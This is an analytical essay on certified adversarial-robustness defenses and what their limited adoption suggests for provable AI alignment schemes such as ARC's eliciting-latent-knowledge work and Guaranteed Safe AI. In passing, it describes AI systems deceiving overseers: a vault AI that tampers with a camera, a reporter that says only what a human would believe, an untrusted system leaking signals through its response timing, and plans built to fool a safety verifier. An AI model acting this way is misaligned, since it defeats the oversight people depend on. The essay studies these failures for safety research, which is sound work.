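The clearest sign of refinement without practical value comes from how papers used the average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 smoothing papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customized the model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of those ten reported the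 average certified radius, and seven of the eight had not improved certified accuracy at every radius, so their claims rested on the average alone.

A useless classifier can have a higher average certified radius than an accurate one. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes, σ is 1, and certification uses the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image. A classifier that gives every image the same label gets a unanimous vote each time. Its radius is 3.8 on the half it gets right and zero on the rest, so it averages 1.9. A classifier that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image gets every image right but averages only about 1.3.

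The measure also rewards work on images that are already easy. Raising a vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to the radius. Raising a share from 0% to 76% adds about the same amount, though it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods raised vote shares on easy images and lowered them on hard ones, compared with simply training on noisy images. They then trained a network by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones, and it set a new record for average certified radius on CIFAR-10.

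Their results show that part of the field spent years improving a measure that could rise while the classifier got worse on many images. They don't show that the theorem or the lack of attacks caused this, since any field can overfit to a flawed measure. The certificates were valid, and standard attacks could not have exposed the problem. Researchers in the same field found it by examining what the measure rewarded.

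### How many papers there are

Most of the literature is uncertified. By September 2025, Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, which includes attacks and defenses of every kind, had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Certified papers were a small minority in the few places where the sources allow a comparison. Only two of the 12 ICLR papers that Athalye and colleagues considered had proofs. Sun and colleagues found 13 general-purpose smoothing papers in five years, whereas a single conference might receive 50 or more defense submissions. The count of 13 understates certified work as a whole because it covers only accepted papers that used Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure.

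Defenses make up a larger share of AI security papers at machine-learning conferences than at security conferences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Security venues had published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defense papers, while AI venues had published 332 and 297. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had more defense papers than attack papers. At the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ECCV, there were 4.6 and 17 of these attack papers for every defense paper.

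A preference for theorems among machine-learning reviewers could explain this pattern, but so could authors sending mathematical papers to the conferences with the most mathematical readers. The survey of certified robustness by Li and colleagues was among the few of the 16 surveys that cited more defenses than attacks, but Zhang attributes this to its subject, which is itself a type of defense. None of these counts tracks certified and uncertified defenses separately over time.

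Zhang also says that an attack paper needs only one success against one model, while readers expect a defense to hold across many models, datasets and attackers. This could favor proofs, because a theorem is one of the few kinds of evidence that can support so broad a claim. But Zhang concludes that AI security rewards defense research too little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it rewarded certified defenses too much.

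### Other reasons to keep working on certificates

Researchers also published the weaknesses of certified defenses early. About a year after Cohen and colleagues' theorem, *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that the largest certified radius around a point can shrink as the number of input values grows, and that too much noise can make a narrow class region disappear from the smoothed classifier. The three papers on smoothing's limits for ℓ∞ changes came out at about the same time. The theorem ruled out successful attacks inside the threat model, but researchers could still criticize the size of the certified radius, the computation required and the usefulness of the guarantee.

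Basic research can be worth publishing without being deployable. Croce and colleagues write that robustness to norm-bounded changes may have benefits outside security, such as making models easier to interpret or adapt to new tasks. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini, who had spent years breaking other people's defenses, called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that had surprised him most. He also asked for more attacks and defenses on practical systems.

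Attacks favored certified defenses in what survived, because they removed most uncertified defenses from serious consideration and could not remove certified ones. The evidence is consistent with a similar selection effect in what got published but doesn't establish one, since reviewers accepted many defenses that were later broken and the main leaderboard gives no credit for proofs. Authors' preference for safe results, separate rankings and mathematical interest could explain the same record. Researchers could test for a publication effect by comparing how ICLR reviewers scored certified and uncertified defenses with similarly modest results, because ICLR makes its reviews public, including those of rejected papers.

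## What does their fate suggest about provable alignment schemes?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, judge proposals by searching for cases where they fail, while others want mathematical proofs that a system is safe. Certified defenses withstood every attack within their threat model but still went mostly unused, and the same might happen to a provable alignment scheme.

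### Builder-breaker review

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tests its ideas by builder-breaker review. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker looks for a situation where the method would fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) demonstrates this on an imaginary vault that holds a diamond.

An AI system runs the vault's machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. The video might look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. A model that predicts the video correctly must somehow represent the tampering. ARC therefore wants to train a "reporter", an added part that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is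 still there.

The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on situations that people fully understand and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker replies that training might instead produce a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both reporters give the same answers in training and differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters. The table shows three later rounds.

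| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| One person runs the vault, tries to fool the others, and labels what really happened | The reporter reasons as well as any person could, but misses tampering that relies on facts nobody knows |
| AI assistants extend human knowledge until people understand what the vault's AI understands | This could take far more computation than training the vault's AI |
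| A search finds the changes to people's picture of the world that best predict the video | The best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" |

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* says that ARC's version of the game allows any counterexample, however improbable. The builder may ask for details and argue that a counterexample contradicts itself, but not just that it is unlikely. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for outside entries, acknowledges that the bad cases may never come up in practice.

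Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for this strictness. A method that works for roughly human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because researchers can test an idea in conversation against a simple imagined example instead of waiting for experiments. A method that survives can then be tested in practice.

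### Programs that seek proofs of safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. Their design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

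One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to be free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model covers the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Other examples are far more ambitious, including household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilizing the climate.

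The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. A certificate for an image classifier would score well because its proof is sound. Its specification is narrow, requiring only that the answer stay the same. Its world model is the threat model, which assumes that the attacker changes the picture by no more than a certain amount. Most attacks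 on certified models worked by violating that assumption, so the record of certified defenses gives more evidence about the world model and the specification than about the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention neural network verification briefly, among related work, but don't discuss certified defenses as a precedent. They acknowledge that specifications are hard to write for open-ended systems. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for instance, someone would have to define harm and model the facts that make advice harmful. A measurable substitute may match human judgment in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimizes for the substitute.

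### The argument from precedent

The case for reading certified defenses as a warning has five steps:

1. A reviewer who looks for counterexamples rejects a scheme when it fails to do what it promises.
2. A scheme can therefore survive by solving the problem, but also by promising very little or by costing so much that nobody would use it.
3. Certified defenses survived in the second way. Their guarantees hold, but mostly for tiny changes and at a high price in accuracy or computation.
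4. Reviewers judge provable alignment schemes in a similar way.
5. So a scheme's survival is weak evidence that developers will adopt it, and research could drift toward schemes that are hard to refute and of little use.

The second step is logically sound, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label has a perfect certificate. The third is true of the guarantees, but it doesn't fully explain why companies ignore them, since most companies also did without less demanding defenses that offer no guarantees.

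The fourth step is the weakest. ARC's rules close much of the gap in the second step because they reject any method that needs far more computation than ordinary training, as the second row of the table shows. The builder also can't weaken the guarantee at will. Researchers on certified defenses could choose a smaller radius and publish, but ARC's reporter has to answer every straightforward question whose answer the model knows. ARC does narrow the task by setting aside borderline and confusing questions, and Christiano and colleagues argue that the narrow version may be enough for safety.

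Builder-breaker review also differs in that a method passes without a proof, when people have tried hard to think of a counterexample and failed. This is closer to the many image classification defenses without proofs that looked strong until someone designed a better attack. ARC's method is more at risk of failing that way than in the way the argument describes.

Guaranteed safe AI fits the argument better, because a proof that holds only inside a world model can be correct but useless. But its advocates don't select proposals by trying to break them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect each system to take less work to verify over time, since developers could reuse a specification and a verification method for each new model. Certified defenses offer little support for this, because although a threat model can be reused, every new network needs its own training and every input needs its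 own certificate.

### What others have concluded from adversarial robustness

Carlini warned alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In a recorded demonstration, he attacked a defense that a leading security conference had published earlier that year. The defended model classified 92% of images correctly, and attacking it in the usual direction raised its accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

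He argued more broadly that the field had written about 9,000 papers on a problem any five-year-old can solve, and that progress on the standard benchmark had leveled off. Alignment looked harder to him because nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He could judge an image defense in two days but thought nobody knew how to judge a defense for a language model. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples.

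Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI allows specifications that use neural networks to recognize concepts such as "human" or "injury". A capable system searching for plans that the verifier will approve could find adversarial examples, meaning plans that fool those networks. The radii that researchers can certify today would offer little protection, because nothing would keep the system's plans close to harmless ones.

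Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) extend the warning to language models in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argue that attacks on image classifiers had a clear goal, a limit on the change and a simple score, and that attacks on language models have none of these. Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack can fool the judge as well as the model being tested. A defense could also use the same judge to block whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score.

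Rando and colleagues see certified defenses as an advantage that researchers have lost. A limit on how much an input could change made such proofs possible, and they see little hope of equally principled defenses for language models. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on small, formal problems like the norm-bounded one, and that those who want practical security study real harms even when the definitions are fuzzy. The argument from precedent, that a well-defined problem can hold a field's attention for too long, points the other way. Separating the two goals answers part of that worry, because a certified defense can be good science without being a security product, provided that its paper says which it is meant to be.

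Andrew Dickson criticized guaranteed safe AI in an essay on the limits of formal verification. Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's central example is the Perseverance spacecraft. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain design errors, but not that the spacecraft would land safely, since a defective transistor could still have caused a failure. He expects at best guarantees about simplified models over short periods, and none against threats such as harmful DNA or misinformation.

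Ammann replied that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. She argues that we can show a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell and rejecting it if one could. She accepts that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Incomplete verifiers for neural networks also err on the safe side by failing to certify some robust inputs, but on deep networks they failed to certify so many that the method became useless. Her reply doesn't settle whether her rule would be tight enough, which is an empirical question.

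She also proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup controller if events depart from the model. This is an advantage for physical systems such as power grids and drones, whose measurements can show that the model is wrong. A certified image classifier can't make this check because it never receives the original picture.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed too much for it. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he objected that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but AI in general to argue that they are necessary. He called the program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter found this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and ARIA, a British research agency, was already funding projects to test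 it. Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

Steve Omohundro, another author of the proposal, came closest in this debate to discussing certified defenses when he conceded under Ammann's post that researchers can prove bounds on simple networks but that this is unlikely to be practical for transformers. He and Ammann therefore want the large model to supply a proof with each solution, and a small "gatekeeper" program to check the proof before the solution can affect the world. The model itself would not be verified. Omohundro also says that formal methods can't guarantee every safety property one might want.

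None of these people uses certified defenses as a precedent for schemes that withstand criticism but go unused. Carlini's talk doesn't mention certified defenses, Rando and colleagues treat them as a benefit of clear definitions, and Dickson draws his examples from spacecraft, vehicles and biology. The precedent is an inference from a single case, the record of certified defenses.

### Differential privacy

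Other schemes with rigorous guarantees have reached users. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is an especially close comparison because the first certificates from randomized smoothing used its definition. The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the main results of the 2020 census.

Differential privacy works by adding random error to published numbers. A statistician reporting how many people in a town have some trait can add noise with an average size of 1/β, where β is the privacy loss. With β = 0.5, the count is off by about two people. That is 10% of a count of 20 but only 0.01% of a count of 20,000, so large totals stay accurate. Randomized smoothing has no equivalent of a large total, because the noise obscures every picture the model has to classify.

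The exact guarantee, which PixelDP borrowed, is that one person's record can make any published result at most about e^β times as likely, or 1.65 times at β = 0.5. For the 2020 redistricting data, the Census Bureau set a total β of 19.61 (17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for the tables about housing), which makes the factor about 330 million. If that were the only limit, someone could go from giving a guess about a person a one-in-a-million chance to being more than 99% sure of it.

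The bureau spread this total over many tables and geographic levels, so an attacker would have to combine them all to approach the limit. Still, the published guarantee was far weaker than those in textbook examples. Trial versions used totals of 4.5 and later about 12, and the bureau raised the figure after data users asked for more accuracy.

The US Census Bureau had a legal reason to adopt provable privacy protection, because the law forbids it to publish data that identify anyone. It had also attacked its own 2010 results and estimated that it could correctly re-identify about 52 million people. No law has required certified defenses, and there has been no known attack of the kind they prevent.

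Differential privacy shows that a provable scheme can win adoption by loosening its guarantee. Cullen and colleagues cite a warning from that field that the conflict between privacy and usefulness tempts system builders to be less open, which can reduce a guarantee to advertising. A widely used alignment scheme could have the same weakness, so adoption, like survival, doesn't prove that a guarantee is strong.

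### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without being able to read it. Craig Gentry published the first workable construction in 2009. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,001. The user encrypts a 1 by adding a small odd number to a multiple of the key, and a 0 by adding a small even number. For example, 5 × 1,001 + 7 = 5,012 and 8 × 1,001 + 3 = 8,011 both encrypt 1.

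Someone without the key can multiply these two numbers. The key holder divides the result by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 7 × 3 = 21, which is odd, so the answer is 1 × 1 = 1. But the small number has grown from 7 and 3 to 21. After a few more multiplications it would exceed 1,001, and the answer would be unreliable. Gentry found a way to refresh an encrypted number, which shrinks its error without revealing the number. In a 2011 implementation, one refresh took between 30 seconds and half an hour, depending on the level of security.

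Years of engineering cut that time to a fraction of a second, but the early consumer products mostly avoided the step. In 2021 Microsoft's Edge browser began using homomorphic encryption to check whether a saved password appears in a list of leaked ones, without Microsoft learning the password. In 2024 Apple used it on the iPhone to look up unknown callers and to recognize landmarks in photographs. These calculations are short and known in advance, so the error never grows too large.

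The guarantee stayed strong while the range of calculations shrank. Anyone without the key learns nothing useful about the data, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This holds for every possible message, not only for those within some radius. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the company computes the right answer, just as a robustness certificate doesn't ensure that a label is correct, but users of a password check mainly want secrecy.

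### What helped these schemes reach users

In both cases, researchers could exactly state a property close to the one users wanted. Certified defenses for image classifiers also guarantee an exact property, but it is defined by the norm of the change to the image. That is a poor substitute for what people want, which is for the answer to change only when the picture's meaning does. For chatbots, people want harmless answers, and nobody has defined "harmless".

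Cullen and colleagues recommend that certified defenses follow the path of cryptography and of OpenDP, an open collection of privacy tools whose developers check both code and proofs. Those developers often built simpler, testable versions of research ideas instead of the newest ones. Using the tools then exposed problems that the theory had left out, including rounding errors and leaks through a program's running time.

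Time may also explain part of the difference. Homomorphic encryption took about 12 years to reach a browser, and differential privacy took 14 to reach the main census tables, although the Census Bureau used a version of it for a commuting map in 2008. Certified defenses are about nine years old. Both comparisons were chosen in hindsight because they succeeded, so they don't show how often a rigorous scheme reaches users.

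### Do AI systems that find proofs change the forecast?

AI systems now find proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. That removes an obstacle that Dalrymple and colleagues considered serious in 2024, when specialists had to do a great deal of work to prove even simple properties of software. Checking a proof was already easy, since a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. A gatekeeper can therefore accept a proof from an untrusted AI system.

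The benefit should be largest for ordinary software, because an AI system can rewrite a program until the desired property is true and then prove it. Ammann suggests that verification like that of seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified by hand at great expense, could become routine.

Better provers would help less with neural networks. They could close the gap for some networks that are more robust than anyone has proved. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is within about three points of the network's accuracy under attack. For most of the images that can't be certified, the attack has already found a change that fools the network, so no prover could certify them. A better prover also can't enlarge the radius from randomized smoothing without more information than the vote shares, because Cohen and colleagues showed that the formula already gives the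 largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

A prover can't help when nobody can state the property it should prove. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specification too, by suggesting specifications, criticizing them and finding cases that two candidates treat differently. Dickson doubts that it will help enough, because he thinks modeling and specification are harder than proving. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft formal models for people to check, much as they now draft code.

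Errors in a specification will be harder to catch than errors in a proof, because a simple program can reject a faulty proof but only human judgment can reject a faulty definition of harm. Researchers needed human labelers to find that the perturbation limit used for certified digit classifiers was large enough to turn one digit into another.

### Questions to add to "can it be broken?"

A reviewer of an alignment scheme could ask these questions as well. Each corresponds to a failure in the record of certified defenses.

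1. *Would the failures that people fear fall inside the guarantee?* Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a change about fifty times larger than a typical certified radius. For an alignment scheme, the reviewer could take a list of feared accidents and mark the ones that the world model includes.

2. *Can the guarantee hold while the outcome is bad?* In one test of a smoothed classifier, almost a quarter of the ImageNet pictures had certificates for wrong labels. A proof that a system follows its specification has the same weakness if the specification is mistaken.

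3. *What does the scheme cost when nothing goes wrong?* The largest Lipschitz-limited network classifies only 41% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly when trained for a radius of 1.0. ARC already counts extra computation against a method, and a reviewer could count lost ability in the same way.

4. *Which parts of the proof rest on measurements?* SmoothLLM's guarantee against jailbreaks depends on a number that researchers estimated from known attacks, so a new attack may not respect it.

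5. *Does the theorem describe the system that will run?* Voráček and Hein showed that rounding errors can make a smoothing certificate false. Ammann suggests limiting an untrusted AI system to one bit of information per use, by requiring a proof that its solution is the only correct one. A commenter replied that the system could still send signals through how long it takes to answer.

6. *Has anyone independent checked the proof?* A 2026 defense for Llama 3 relied on a theorem with a faulty threshold, and the original proof that verifying neural networks is NP-complete also contained errors. Computer-checked proofs could remove most mistakes of this kind.

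7. *Could a useless scheme score well on the measure of progress?* A classifier that gives every picture the same label can beat an accurate one on average certified radius. A reviewer could try the measure on a system that refuses every request.

8. *Who would have to adopt it, and what would make them do so?* Companies that buy machine learning as a finished service can't retrain a model to make it certifiable. For most alignment schemes, the companies that train the largest models would have to bear the cost, and a reviewer could ask their engineers how much computation and ability they would give up for the guarantee.
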